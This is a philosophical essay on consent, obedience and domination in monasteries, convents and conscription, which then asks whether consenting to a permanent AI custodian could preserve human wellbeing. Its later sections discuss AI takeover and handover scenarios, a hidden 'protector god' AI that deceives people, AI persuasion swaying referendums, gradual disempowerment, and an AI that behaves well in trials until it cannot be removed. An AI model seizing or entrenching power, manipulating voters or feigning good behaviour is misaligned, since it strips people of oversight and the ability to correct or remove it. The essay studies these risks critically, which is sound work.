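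### How a free entry can turn into coercion

Members who still want to belong can also lose their freedom. Dysmas de Lassus was head of the Carthusians, one of the strictest Catholic orders, when he wrote *Abuses in the Religious Life and the Path to Healing* (English edition 2023). He has lived under a vow of obedience all his adult life and defends the vow. In his account, abuse begins when superiors treat their own will as God's and try to control what members think as well as what they do.

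In an invented case, a woman of 24 joins a small new community because she admires its founder. She promises to obey the founder, and at this point the constraint is chosen. The founder then asks her to share her private thoughts as a way to grow spiritually. Canon law forbids superiors to press members for this, but the woman doesn't know that, and she trusts the founder.

The founder now knows about the woman's doubts and can answer them before she voices them to anyone else. If the woman thinks a decision is unfair, the founder tells her that this is pride. The founder treats any objection as evidence of a fault in her, so she stops relying on her own judgement. The founder then limits her phone calls and discourages close friendships inside the community, saying that both distract her from prayer. Soon nobody is left who might tell her that other convents don't work like this.

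Each demand goes only slightly further than the last, and her promise to obey seems to cover it. She gives up her studies, then works longer hours, and then agrees to keep certain things from her family. By 34 she has no qualifications and no savings, and she believes that leaving would be a betrayal of God. Nothing physically stops her from leaving, but she no longer has a tolerable alternative.

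There may be no single day when her consent ended. She agreed to enter, and for most of the ten years she would have sincerely said that she approved of the life, so neither her initial consent nor her continuing approval would have revealed the problem in time. Asking whether she could refuse one order and remain in good standing would have been more informative. Even Benedict's rule gives a monk only limited room to refuse. If the abbot orders something impossible, the monk may explain why he can't do it, but if the abbot insists, he must try.

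Her promise also differs from ordinary precommitment. Ulysses told his sailors exactly what to do and for how long, so he could judge the plan beforehand. By promising to obey another person, she hands over decisions that neither of them has thought of yet. The extent of her commitment depends on the character of whoever holds the office, which can change when the founder dies or gains more power.

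The inquiry into Jean Vanier documents this kind of exploitation unusually well. Vanier founded L'Arche, a network of communities in which people with and without learning disabilities live together, and many Catholics regarded him as a living saint. In January 2023, nearly four years after his death, a commission of researchers appointed by L'Arche reported that he had engaged in sexual acts or intimate gestures with at least 25 adult women, none of whom had a disability. This often happened while he was their spiritual guide. Some of the women saw themselves as victims, and others as consenting partners. The commission placed all the relationships on a continuum of confusion, control and abuse.

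The women who thought they had consented were poorly placed to judge what the contact was, because Vanier gave it a religious meaning and they relied on him to tell them what was holy. Someone can sincerely agree to an act and still be mistaken about what it is, especially when the person they would ask about it benefits from the mistake.

People can come under this kind of pressure without having taken vows. In The Pillar's *‘You just feel so defeated’* (2026), women who had been in training with the Sisters Adorers of the Royal Heart of Jesus allege manipulative spiritual practices and a culture of intimidation and fear. They say they have been told that Vatican officials will investigate. Several of the women were postulants who had made no vows, so if their allegations are true, a formal right to leave did little to protect them while they were there.

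Outsiders could intervene earlier than they usually do. Di Marzio, an expert interviewed by Global Sisters Report, says that bishops are often unprepared for psychological and spiritual abuse and do nothing because they fear a scandal. She recommends that they pay attention to the first small signs of something strange, set up a group of specialist advisers, and work with former members as well as current ones. Former members may be bitter, but they no longer need the superior's permission to speak, and they have been able to compare the community with life outside it.

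## What consent can and cannot justify

Suppose a woman sincerely promises, without being forced, to obey the founder of her community, and is sincerely content ten years later. It is still unclear whether she could rightly give away her power to choose, and whether she is free now. Studies of wellbeing can't answer either question, because happiness and freedom don't always go together.

### Selling oneself into slavery

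John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued that the state should leave adults alone in matters that affect only themselves. But he thought the law was right to treat an agreement to become a slave as void. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We leave people's voluntary choices alone out of concern for their liberty.
2. A person's voluntary choice is evidence that he finds the result desirable, or at least bearable, and he usually does best by pursuing his good in his own way.
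3. Someone who sells himself into slavery uses his liberty once and gives up all later use of it.
4. He therefore defeats the purpose for which we were leaving him alone. His staying also stops being evidence that the life suits him, because he can't leave.
5. So the principle of freedom cannot require that he be "free not to be free".

The fourth step's point about evidence is hard to dispute, and it also applies to perpetual vows. The rest of the argument is more controversial because it assumes that the purpose of letting people choose is to preserve their ability to choose later.

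Mill thought his reasons applied well beyond slavery. He doubted that any agreement, except those about money, should leave people no freedom at all to withdraw. Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian reformer, had argued that the law should enforce promises of personal service only for a limited time. Mill considered this too simple. A man who has encouraged others to plan their lives around his promise has obligations to them, and stronger obligations to any children he has. But Mill thought these obligations were mainly moral and should make little difference to the man's legal right to leave.

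Since Mill was writing about what the law should enforce, his argument is a stronger objection to some enlistment contracts than to monastic vows, which most states don't enforce. Humboldt's time limit would allow an American soldier's original contract and make the stop-loss extensions look much worse. (Mill could still defend holding soldiers to their terms, because a deserter may endanger other people.)

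Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, agreed with Mill's rule but not with his argument for it. In *Harm to Self*, he distinguishes a person's freedom (the options open to him) from his autonomy (his right to decide about his own life). Mill would overrule a man's present autonomy to protect his future freedom. If that were a good enough reason, the state could also ban cigarettes and fried food, because people who die early lose all their remaining options.

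Feinberg argues that giving up autonomy is at least coherent. He imagines that Canada's parliament votes unanimously to join the United States, but foreign threats stop the union. Canada would stay independent, but it could fairly complain that others had violated its sovereignty. Feinberg thinks a person prevented from giving up his independence could make the same complaint. Such a person need not be mad or desperate. He might want the humility of the lowest position, which is no stranger than living as a hermit in the desert, or he might accept slavery in return for ten million dollars paid to medical research.

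One reply on Mill's behalf is that he never treated autonomy as a separate right. Fuchs (2001) argues that Mill was a consistent utilitarian, for whom autonomy and people's good were closely linked, and that this explains the exception for slavery. This reading makes Mill more consistent but doesn't remove Feinberg's worry, because if liberty matters only because it does people good, an official who really knew better could overrule them.

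Feinberg would not enforce slavery contracts either, but for other reasons. Enforcement would mean hunting down runaways, returning them in irons and prosecuting anyone who helped them. Courts also have no reliable way to tell whether someone has freely agreed to something so extreme. It might be better to turn away a hundred genuine volunteers than to enslave one person by mistake. Feinberg adds that nobody can give up responsibility for what he does. A voluntary slave who murders someone on his master's orders is still guilty, and the same would be true of a monk or soldier who had promised to obey.

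Feinberg's position also leaves room to protect people whose consent is doubtful. As Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg always considers it a good reason for a law if the law prevents people from harming themselves through choices that are not substantially voluntary. Feinberg could therefore have supported the Council of Trent's rule that a bishop must question each girl before she took her vows. But he rejects overruling her once it is clear that she has decided for herself.

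In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick defends a state that does little more than protect people's rights. He believes a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery, because people may agree to restrictions that no government could rightly impose on them. It would also let him bind himself never to do so. But nobody may make such a choice for someone else, so if a whole generation contracted away its freedom, the free system would start again when its children came of age.

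Feinberg's view seems the most convincing of the three, because a person can have the right to make a promise without anyone else having the right to force them to keep it. On this view, the state should let a novice promise lifelong obedience, but the abbot may not force him to stay.

### Obeying and staying autonomous

A monk who had every right to take his vows might not be autonomous afterwards, though the philosopher Gerald Dworkin thinks he can be. Dworkin holds that autonomy depends on how people relate to their own desires, and that a tyrant or a slave could be autonomous. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, sets out his two conditions. The person must identify with his desires and values after reflecting on them critically, and nothing must have influenced that reflection in a way that makes it alien to him. Reflection under hypnosis would fail the second condition, as would reflection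 shaped by a founder who treats every doubt as pride.

The best argument for this view is that the alternative seems to make devotion incompatible with autonomy. People who commit themselves to a cause, a child or a god let someone else's needs decide much of what they do. If that made them less autonomous, autonomy would be a virtue mainly of people with few attachments. Dworkin can say that a monk who has thought hard about obedience, and still wants it, governs himself by obeying, and that he stays autonomous all his life if he never regrets his vows.

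But it is hard to say which influences make someone's reflection alien. A novitiate is meant to change what a person wants, and so is a good education. Vice argues that a person can meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still not be autonomous. Feminist philosophers disagree about similar cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* lists people who defer excessively to others and people who have unconsciously adapted their preferences to oppressive conditions.

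Oshana (1998), in *Personal Autonomy and Society*, argues that a person's state of mind cannot be enough to make her autonomous, because autonomy also requires certain relations with other people. Two servants might be equally content and have reflected equally carefully on their lives, but the first could give notice tomorrow, while the second's employer decides where she lives, whom she meets and whether she may leave. Only the first has much control over her life, because if the second changed her mind, her situation would stay the same.

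On this view, a monk who never regrets his vows may still lack autonomy, depending on what would happen if he did regret them. A boy whose parents gave him to a medieval monastery could not have left if he had wanted to. A Trappist today could leave, though he would have to give up a lot, so he has more control over his life than the boy had. But while he stays, his superiors decide most of what he does.

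Telling a thoughtful nun who has never wanted to live any other way that she lacks autonomy may seem insulting. But according to the publisher's summary of a later book, Oshana accepts that our commitment to autonomy can give way to other considerations. She could therefore say that the nun has given up something valuable for something that matters more to her, and has not necessarily made a mistake. Dworkin would deny that the nun has lost any autonomy.

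This disagreement is partly about words. Feinberg points out that someone can autonomously choose a life in which they no longer live autonomously. Dworkin's account fits the choice better, and Oshana's fits the life that follows. But the two accounts also differ in their practical implications. If autonomy depends only on a person's attitudes, a contented monk loses none of it when somebody quietly bolts the monastery gate. Oshana's account gives a reason to object to the bolt even though the monk will never try to leave.

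### The young Russian and his older self

Suppose instead that the monk does come to regret his vows. Precommitment can help people resist temptation, but the authority of an earlier decision over someone who has calmly changed his mind is less clear. Parfit discusses a case of this kind first in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) and again in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, whatever he says later. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

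Normally, the person who received a promise can cancel it. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. There are exceptions when something clouds a person's judgement, such as when an addicted smoker begs for the cigarettes he asked a friend to withhold. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. His wife can consider herself still bound by her promise only if she believes that he is, in some sense, not the man she made it to.

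Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably believe this. On his view, a person's identity over time consists in connections such as memories, intentions and traits of character. When these become weak enough, we can naturally speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife loves the young man she married and feels bound to him, much as she might to someone who had died.

A monk who takes perpetual vows is in a different position from the Russian, because he makes a promise rather than receiving one. Parfit suggests that if someone is only weakly connected to his earlier self, it is more plausible that he starts with a clean slate, though Parfit adds that this doesn't strictly follow. A monk of fifty who has little in common with the man who took the vows at thirty might therefore owe less than he promised.

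Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the same reasoning undermines the Russian's plan. If one self can't bind another, the young socialist had no right to give away land that would belong to his later self. Twenty years would probably have changed his wife too, so her promise might no longer bind her. Her marriage vows might also have lapsed, in which case she would not be the wife whose consent the document requires. Beck concludes that in Parfit's world nobody could sincerely make a long-term promise.

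Feinberg avoids these difficulties by treating the Russian as one man who has changed. When someone's earlier and later wishes conflict, Feinberg asks which was more fully voluntary. If a man asks a friend to wake him at five and ignore his protests, the friend should ignore them. A monk who grumbles when woken at 3:40 is in much the same position. But if both wishes are fully voluntary, the earlier one prevails when the person knowingly gave up the right to revoke it. The Russian foresaw this change of heart, so it can't be a reason to release his wife from her promise. Feinberg allows that she might be right to relent if refusing would make her husband permanently miserable, but she should then admit that she is breaking her promise.

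*How should we treat our future selves?* gives the later self more protection. It proposes that people have a duty to preserve their own future agency, and that a future self has a right to live by her own principles. A perpetual vow is hard to reconcile with that right unless there is some way out of the vow.

The earlier self has a better claim over property than over daily life. The Russian can still think, work and vote as a conservative after losing his estates, but a monk who has lost his faith would have to spend every day acting as if he still had it. Mill's exception for agreements about money supports this distinction. The Catholic rules are also less rigid than the Russian's plan, because the Church claims the authority to release a monk from his promise to God, while the Russian tried to ensure that nobody would ever release his wife.

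### The kind master

*Domination* means being subject to a power that can interfere at will, even if it never does. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that to be free is not to be dominated. On this account, a slave whose master lets her do whatever she likes is still unfree, because he could withdraw his permission. Pettit holds that she would be unfree even if she had agreed to be his slave. Her agreement would explain how the master got his power, but it would not limit how he used it.

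Pettit accepts some kinds of precommitment. In one of his examples, someone who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and tells the friend to return it only at 24 hours' notice. The friend may refuse to hand it over tonight but does not dominate the drinker, because the drinker set the terms and can have the key back tomorrow. A vow of obedience is closer to letting the friend decide when to return the key and what else to lock up.

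How much a monk is dominated depends less on how he entered than on what can stop his superior. A monk under Benedict's rule and a member of a modern order may have consented equally freely, but the modern superior has less unchecked power because members can appeal against dismissal.

On Pettit's account, an imposed constraint can involve less domination than a chosen one. Finnish men have to serve, but the law limits what officers may do to them, and as citizens they can vote for the parliament that makes that law. A nun who freely joined a community ruled by its founder may have no comparable protection. Conscription is still imposed, and a conscript who voted against it has only a very small share in controlling it. But the comparison shows that consent and protection from arbitrary power can each exist without the other.

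One objection is that a reliably kind master does no harm. Matthew Kramer, a legal philosopher, imagines a giant who is strong enough to rule the villagers around him but dislikes the idea and goes to live alone in the hills. It seems odd to call the villagers unfree because of him. Kramer thinks their freedom depends on how likely the giant is to interfere, so if there is almost no chance that he will, they have lost almost none of it. Critics also point out that a large enough group could overpower anybody, so if mere ability were enough for domination, everyone would be dominated all the time.

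The kind master's slave differs from the villagers because her master already decides what she may do, and custom or law supports him. Feinberg notes that a slave with a humane owner might have more options than she had when free, but that she would hold them all as privileges he could revoke. She might flatter him or hide her opinions to keep these privileges, in which case his power affects how she lives even though he never uses it.

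If she doesn't, because he is kind and she knows it, the objection is much stronger. Her life may then go as well as a free person's, and Pettit can say only that she lacks the standing of someone who doesn't need another person's goodwill. Many people would want that standing, but losing it may not always outweigh large benefits such as safety from war or hunger.

In practice, a subordinate would find it hard to know whether a master was reliably kind. Many of the people around Jean Vanier thought he was a saint. Superiors are also replaced, so a nun who trusts one may later find herself under another. Limits on a superior's power are useful even when the current one doesn't need them, because members can't wait to find out which superiors do. The objection would be harder to answer if the ruler never died or changed, as with an ideally stable AI custodian, and people had good reason to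 trust it in the first place.

### Freedom to leave

Some political theorists rely on members' freedom to leave a group rather than on limits to its authority. Chandran Kukathas argues that a group may live by strict and even illiberal rules as long as its members are free to leave. In his view, members who stay accept the group's authority, and outsiders should not reform it on their behalf. He accepts that people can lose a great deal by leaving but denies that this makes them unfree. Someone with an extremely well-paid job would give up a lot by resigning, but she is free to resign.

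Many people want a life that outsiders would find oppressive, and this view allows them to choose it. It also avoids giving governments the power to decide which religions treat their members acceptably, a power they have often abused. On Kukathas's view, the Amish could keep shunning people who leave after baptism, because refusing to associate with people does not prevent them from leaving.

The comparison with a well-paid job is weaker for a Hutterite, because an employee who resigns still has a life outside the job. The abstract of *Exit, freedom and gender* (Kukathas, 2013) acknowledges that a right of exit depends on several things, including the group, the society outside it and the person's status.

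In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), Susan Moller Okin objects that a person's ability to leave a strict group depends partly on their status in it. She argues that the members who most need to leave are often the least able to, and that many of them are women. In some groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young to men their families choose, and grow up believing that they should defer to men. By the time a woman has a good reason to leave, she may have no way to earn a living and little confidence that she could manage alone. Even if she has a right to leave, she must choose between putting up with bad treatment and losing the people she loves.

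Most petitions to annul forced vows came from men, which supports this. The Amish figures are less clear. Women in the Ohio settlement left about as often as men, which could mean that they were just as able to leave, or that they had more reason to leave but were less able to, and the two effects cancelled out.

Nozick saw part of this problem. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he observes that it is more reasonable to tell someone not to join a community than to tell her to leave after she has spent much of her life there. He suggests that people could negotiate a clause when they join that requires the community to compensate them if it later changes its rules, and they could use the money to leave. He also wants a central authority to enforce the right to leave, and thinks children must somehow learn what other ways of life exist. But a child born in a colony never negotiated such a clause,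 and her parents may object to her learning about other ways of life.

Freedom to leave seems necessary to justify a strict group's authority over adults, but not sufficient. A woman who can leave a convent still has a legitimate complaint if her superior abuses her. If she stays only because she would be destitute outside, her staying is a weak endorsement of the convent.

Making exit easier can leave the members who stay worse off. In the invented kibbutz where everyone receives 140, an engineer who could earn 130 outside would leave if she could take her share of the property, and equal sharing might then collapse. But the kibbutz could afford to pay each leaver the equivalent of 8 a year. The engineer would then have 138 outside and would still be better off staying. A member who could earn only 60 outside would have 68. She would be much poorer than in the kibbutz, but if she was unhappy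 enough, the extra 8 might allow her to go.

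## Could consent to an AI custodian preserve wellbeing?

A nun who distrusts her superior can wait for a new one, or leave for a society with other rules. If an AI custodian never died and governed everywhere, she could do neither. Some people may still hope that humans would live well under a custodian if they agreed to it first, as monks agree to their vows. That hope depends on four premises:

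1. People fare better under a constraint they chose than under the same constraint imposed on them.
2. Their consent causes much of the difference.
3. Consent to an AI custodian would be consent of the same kind.
4. The benefit would last once nobody could leave, and would reach people who never agreed.

### How much a vote might add

The first premise is plausible, but the evidence for it is poor. Most groups that do well under strict rules also choose whom to admit and lose their unhappiest members. Among Americans who served in the Vietnam era, volunteers seem to have suffered more lasting harm than men who served only because of the draft lottery, though the two groups differed in many ways besides consent.

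The claim that consent causes much of the difference has even less support. Choosing a puzzle makes people keener on it, but students who felt freer to refuse to write an essay did not agree more with its argument afterwards. Bavarian nuns chose their vows as freely as monks did, but lived no longer than other women. Any separate effect of consent may be small compared with the effects of work, company and purpose.

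This weakens both the hopeful argument and the most pessimistic one. If consent adds little, a vote would do little to make custody bearable, and custody without a vote might not feel much worse than the same custody with one. How the custodian used its power would matter more than how it got it. Self-determination theory supports a similar conclusion, because it implies that a vote in 2040 would help someone in 2060 only if she still accepted the arrangement for her own reasons.

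### Kinds of custodian

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve possible futures with advanced AI that the physicist Max Tegmark describes in his book *Life 3.0*. In four of them, an AI has something like a custodian's power.

| Scenario | What the AI does | What people could consent to |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | Openly runs society and enforces strict rules, which most people think is a good thing | The whole arrangement, before or after it starts |
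| Gatekeeper | Interferes only as much as it must to prevent another superintelligence | One permanent limit, which they could understand in advance |
| Protector god | Makes people happy while hiding so well that many doubt it exists | Very little once it is in place, since many don't know about it |
| Zookeeper | Keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate | Probably nothing they would want |

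The benevolent dictator is most like an abbot, because people know who rules them and can form an opinion about it. The gatekeeper is more like the mast to which Ulysses had himself tied, because its purpose is specific. The protector god intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling that they control their own destiny. If that feeling is what protects wellbeing, people could benefit without consenting to anything. One generation might vote to forget that it had a ruler, but its children would be deceived without having agreed to it.

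Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, defend a narrower device called the God Machine, a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks those that would lead to atrocious acts. They argue that it would leave people with extensive freedom, and that preventing harm to victims justifies the loss of freedom it does cause. In a passage quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, they add that the law already forbids serious crime, so the machine would only make impossible what nobody was free to do.

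In reply, Harris (2016) asks in *Moral Blindness* whether anything could count as moral enhancement if it stopped people from autonomously choosing to try to be good. Someone who has never been able to commit murder gets no credit for refraining. But most people seldom think about murder, so they might live under the God Machine for years without noticing it, and their wellbeing would probably not suffer.

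Persson and Savulescu's defence of the God Machine does not depend on consent, just as the police don't need a murderer's permission to stop him. Because the defence rests on protecting victims, it can't justify much more than the God Machine. A custodian with the final say over humanity's future would also decide many questions on which no victim needs protecting, such as whether people settle other planets.

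### The case for handing over

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. Developers could make them more virtuous than people, since evolution gave humans each virtue only to a limited degree. AIs could also be far more intelligent and act quickly enough to deal with threats that develop faster than humans can deliberate.

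Bentham's Bulldog would not hand over power to AIs yet. There should first be strong evidence that they are not scheming, and they should have stable preferences, be good at philosophy and be willing to revise their values. They should also have proved themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company, and then advised on the big decisions for a time before making them.

Bentham's Bulldog answers the objection that this would disenfranchise people by arguing that voters already hand power to elected representatives, and that the quality of decisions may matter rather than who makes them. Most future minds may also be digital, and humans might neglect them terribly. If so, AI rule could benefit billions of beings for every human who lost a say. As a compromise, humans could keep "unfettered control over the solar system" while the AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe.

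This is a serious argument, but little of it concerns human wellbeing. If the AIs decided that digital minds needed the resources more, the case for handing control to them would be as strong as before, and humans might be worse off. The comparison with elected representatives also omits voters' ability to replace their representatives at the next election. Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs that can change their own minds, but that would not give people the power to change the AIs.

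### The case for refusing

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's account of domination to reject even a perfectly kind custodian. A pet allowed to roam the house is still under its owner's power. On this account, power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can challenge how it is used and, if they remain unconvinced, stop it. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but Sparrow thinks a superintelligent AI could defeat any attempt to limit it.

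Sparrow doubts that designers could make a superintelligence incapable of wanting to harm anyone. Even if they could, fixing the custodian's motives would also fix its idea of what is good for people, which might turn out to be wrong.

Sparrow also predicts that people who know they survive only because a superior allows it will try to please that superior, worry that their luck may run out, and find it harder to make plans. If so, custody would damage wellbeing as well as freedom. These effects seem likely under a custodian whose decisions people couldn't predict. They are much less likely under one that had treated three generations well, and the protector god would cause no such anxiety because people wouldn't know they had a superior. Sparrow would still call those people unfree, with good reason, but they might be very happy.

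A reader's comment on Bentham's Bulldog's essay at Forethought distinguishes agency over one's own life from human control of society's biggest questions. Most people have almost no political power now but still decide whom to marry and what to do on Saturday. They might have more of this everyday freedom under a benevolent AI than under their present governments. But someone with almost no influence over an election still benefits when other voters remove a bad government, and nobody could remove a bad custodian.

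Some leading AI companies say they do not want such an arrangement. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, writes on interest.co.nz that advanced AI should stay controllable and that developers must never build "an unbounded entity with total autonomy". Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models forbids them to "kill or disempower" humanity, according to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026). It is debatable whether a custodian that people had voted for would break such a rule. Sparrow would presumably say that it would, because the vote would not stop the custodian from dominating them.

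### Purpose in a solved world

Even a custodian that people welcomed might take away the sense of purpose that helps make strict communities good to live in. In Grinde's survey, commune members who had found a meaning in life were the most satisfied. Monks and soldiers usually have work that somebody needs. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world" where human effort no longer serves any practical purpose.

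This goes beyond losing one's job. *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) explains that AI could do almost anything better than a person could, including that person's self-improvement. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* takes up Bostrom's example of parenting. If an AI nanny would raise a child better, a father who enjoys reading bedtime stories has to wonder whether he reads them for the child or for himself.

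Trappists might cope better than most people under an AI custodian. An AI choir could sing the psalms more accurately at four in the morning, but a monk who believes that God wants his prayers still has a reason to get up and sing. People also still play chess, although computers have beaten the best players for decades. A conscript guarding a border that a machine guards better would find it harder to believe in his work.

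The loss of purpose comes mainly from what AI can do, and only partly from its authority. Humans who kept the final say over equally capable machines could face most of the same problem, so neither consenting to a custodian nor refusing one would solve it. But custody would also take away the work of governing, which gives some people a purpose.

### Agreeing beforehand and approving afterwards

People can refuse an AI custodian before they hand over power, but by the time they know what life under it is like, refusing may no longer change anything. A Catholic novice experiences religious life for a year or more while she is still free to leave, whereas a species that hands over power all at once has no such trial period.

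Approval might well rise after a permanent handover even if the AI were a mediocre custodian. Laurin and colleagues found that people viewed a restriction more favourably when it was certain, and Gilbert and Ebert's students grew fonder of a photograph once they could not exchange it. Suppose an AI took power without asking and won 80% of the vote in a referendum five years later. Its supporters might all be sincere, but the result wouldn't show that they would have agreed to let it take power.

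An earlier vote could also be less free than it looked. People are most likely to accept a protective AI when they are frightened, perhaps of a war or of a more dangerous AI. If the only alternative is catastrophe, they have not freely chosen custody, just as boys did not freely choose the monastery when their fathers threatened to ship them to the Indies. It would also matter who had created the danger. A patient who agrees to surgery to save her life has a complaint against the surgeon only if the surgeon poisoned her.

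### How far AI can move opinion

An abbot can influence what his monks think, but only by ordinary human means. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much AI can change people's political opinions in a short conversation. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. One version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A month after talking to an earlier version, people retained 36% to 42% of the original change.

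The models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so voters deciding on a custodian could feel well informed by a conversation that had misled them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments that compared AI with skilled human persuaders. AI beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. It was still 4.1 points ahead after the debaters had practised against it and studied what it would have said in their place.

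The AI's advantage came from the length and speed of its replies. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human lengths and speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters.

Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. Some of them would probably have changed their answer anyway, so the overall 16.5-point gap between AI and humans is more informative than either figure. If 60 of every 100 voters opposed a custodian and all 60 had such a conversation, AI would win over about ten more of them than humans would, which could easily decide a close referendum.

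People would probably be harder to sway in a real campaign. These conversations were in text, lasted minutes and covered ordinary policy questions, with nobody arguing the other side. People would think longer about who should rule them, and opponents of custody could use AI too. The danger is greater after a handover, when the custodian might run the schools and the news as well as argue its own case.

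### Approval as a measure of harm

Might people at least notice if AI was influencing them badly? *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The study used AI to classify each one by its potential to give people false beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe type was potential for false beliefs, found in only 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three.

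In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, for instance by sending a message the AI wrote that they later felt "wasn't me". The method partly explains this contrast, because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's regret. Still, the contrast suggests that people dislike bad guidance once they recognise it, and may like it until then.

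A custodian that measured its success by people's approval could score well by misleading them. Sharma and colleagues don't think deferring to someone is harmful in itself, and they note that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority. They worry more when people do so without informed consent or safeguards. Their data can't show how people would respond to a ruler, since people can stop using a chatbot whenever they want.

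### Who says they would let AI decide

Many people already say they would trust AI with political decisions. In a survey reported in the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019), a quarter of Europeans preferred AI to politicians for making policy. More recently, 58% of respondents trusted AI chatbots more than elected representatives, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*. Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked above AI. The project's findings come from seven rounds of surveys with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, according to its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*.

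In a later round, with 1,103 people in 69 countries, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project also found that people strongly preferred AI that helps them understand issues and make their own choices.

These answers reflect people's views of politicians as much as their views of AI. Someone who thinks a chatbot would set a better budget than her parliament has not agreed to let it set every budget from now on. A more useful survey would describe a specific custodian and randomly vary whether respondents are told that people could remove it. If support collapsed when removal was impossible, most of those 36.6% would be looking for a better adviser or government rather than volunteering for custody.

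### Losing influence without deciding to

People might never get to vote on whether to have an AI custodian. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing it or anyone deciding to hand it over. In their scenario, a firm lets AI choose its investments because its competitors do. As AI replaces workers, people lose the bargaining power their labour gave them. A government funded by taxes on AI profits then has less reason to care what its citizens want, and companies can use their growing wealth to change laws and public opinion.

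People could become richer throughout this process and might agree to nearly every step. The invented nun also agreed to each demand as she gave up her studies, then her friends, then her phone calls. But she had at least made one large promise at the start, whereas people in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario would never have consented to the arrangement as a whole.

Bentham's Bulldog expects that even a gradual handover would include some distinct decisions, such as whether to give AIs control of the legal system. Such a decision would be a natural occasion for a referendum, but voting no might be ruinous if AI already ran most of the economy by then. The scenario also depends on uninterrupted technological progress, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, identifies as an assumption they share. If AI stopped improving while employers still needed people,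 people would keep much of their influence.

### What a monastery has and a custodian lacks

Members of a monastery benefit from the larger society around it even if they never leave. A bishop or a court can intervene, and visitors and former members can tell the monks that other houses don't work like theirs. Under a worldwide custodian, there would be no outside society to do these things. Researchers would even find it hard to tell whether custody was harming people, because they would have nobody outside it to compare them with.

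An abbot lives under the rule he enforces. When he gets up at 3:40 a.m., he shows his monks that he thinks it is worth doing. An AI that never sleeps can't show this, and it would not suffer under its own bad rules as he would. It might be wiser than any abbot, but people would have to judge its sincerity in some other way.

An abbot who made life unbearable would eventually have no monks to sing the psalms or run the farm. Kulveit and colleagues think that economies and states serve human interests largely because they need human labour. A custodian that could do everything itself would lose nothing if people went on strike. Consent to it would therefore differ from a monastic vow, because those who had consented would have very little left to bargain with.

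### People who never voted

Suppose 70% of adults vote for a custodian. Assume also that 1.5% of adults die each year, the same number come of age, and supporters and opponents die at the same rate. After *n* years, the share of living adults who voted yes is 70% × 0.985ⁿ. It falls below half after 23 years and to about 28% after 60. If the custodian greatly extended people's lives, the original voters might outnumber everyone else for centuries, which would be worse for the young in a different way.

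Later generations would not necessarily be unhappy. Most people raised Amish join the church, and Orderic Vitalis thanked God for a life his father had chosen for him. But the infants who slept in kibbutz children's houses had never known anything else and still seem to have suffered from it. Later generations might do well if custody was good for people, but their grandparents' consent would do little to help them if it wasn't.

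The 30% who voted no would immediately lose the chance to improve their lives by leaving, like the unhappy monks in the invented monastery with a locked door. Finality might make contented people a little more contented, as it did with the photographs, but the gain would have to be large to make up for that loss.

### Trial periods and renewable terms

A trial could start small. A city might give an AI control of its transport, then its budget, and take back control if people disliked the results. Bentham's Bulldog's proposal to test AIs on low-stakes decisions is similar. Such a trial would show whether the AI was competent and whether people enjoyed living with it. It would show less about how the AI would behave once nobody could remove it, because an AI that wanted power would have good reason to behave well until then. It also couldn't show how people would fare with nowhere else to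 go, because unhappy residents could move to the next town.

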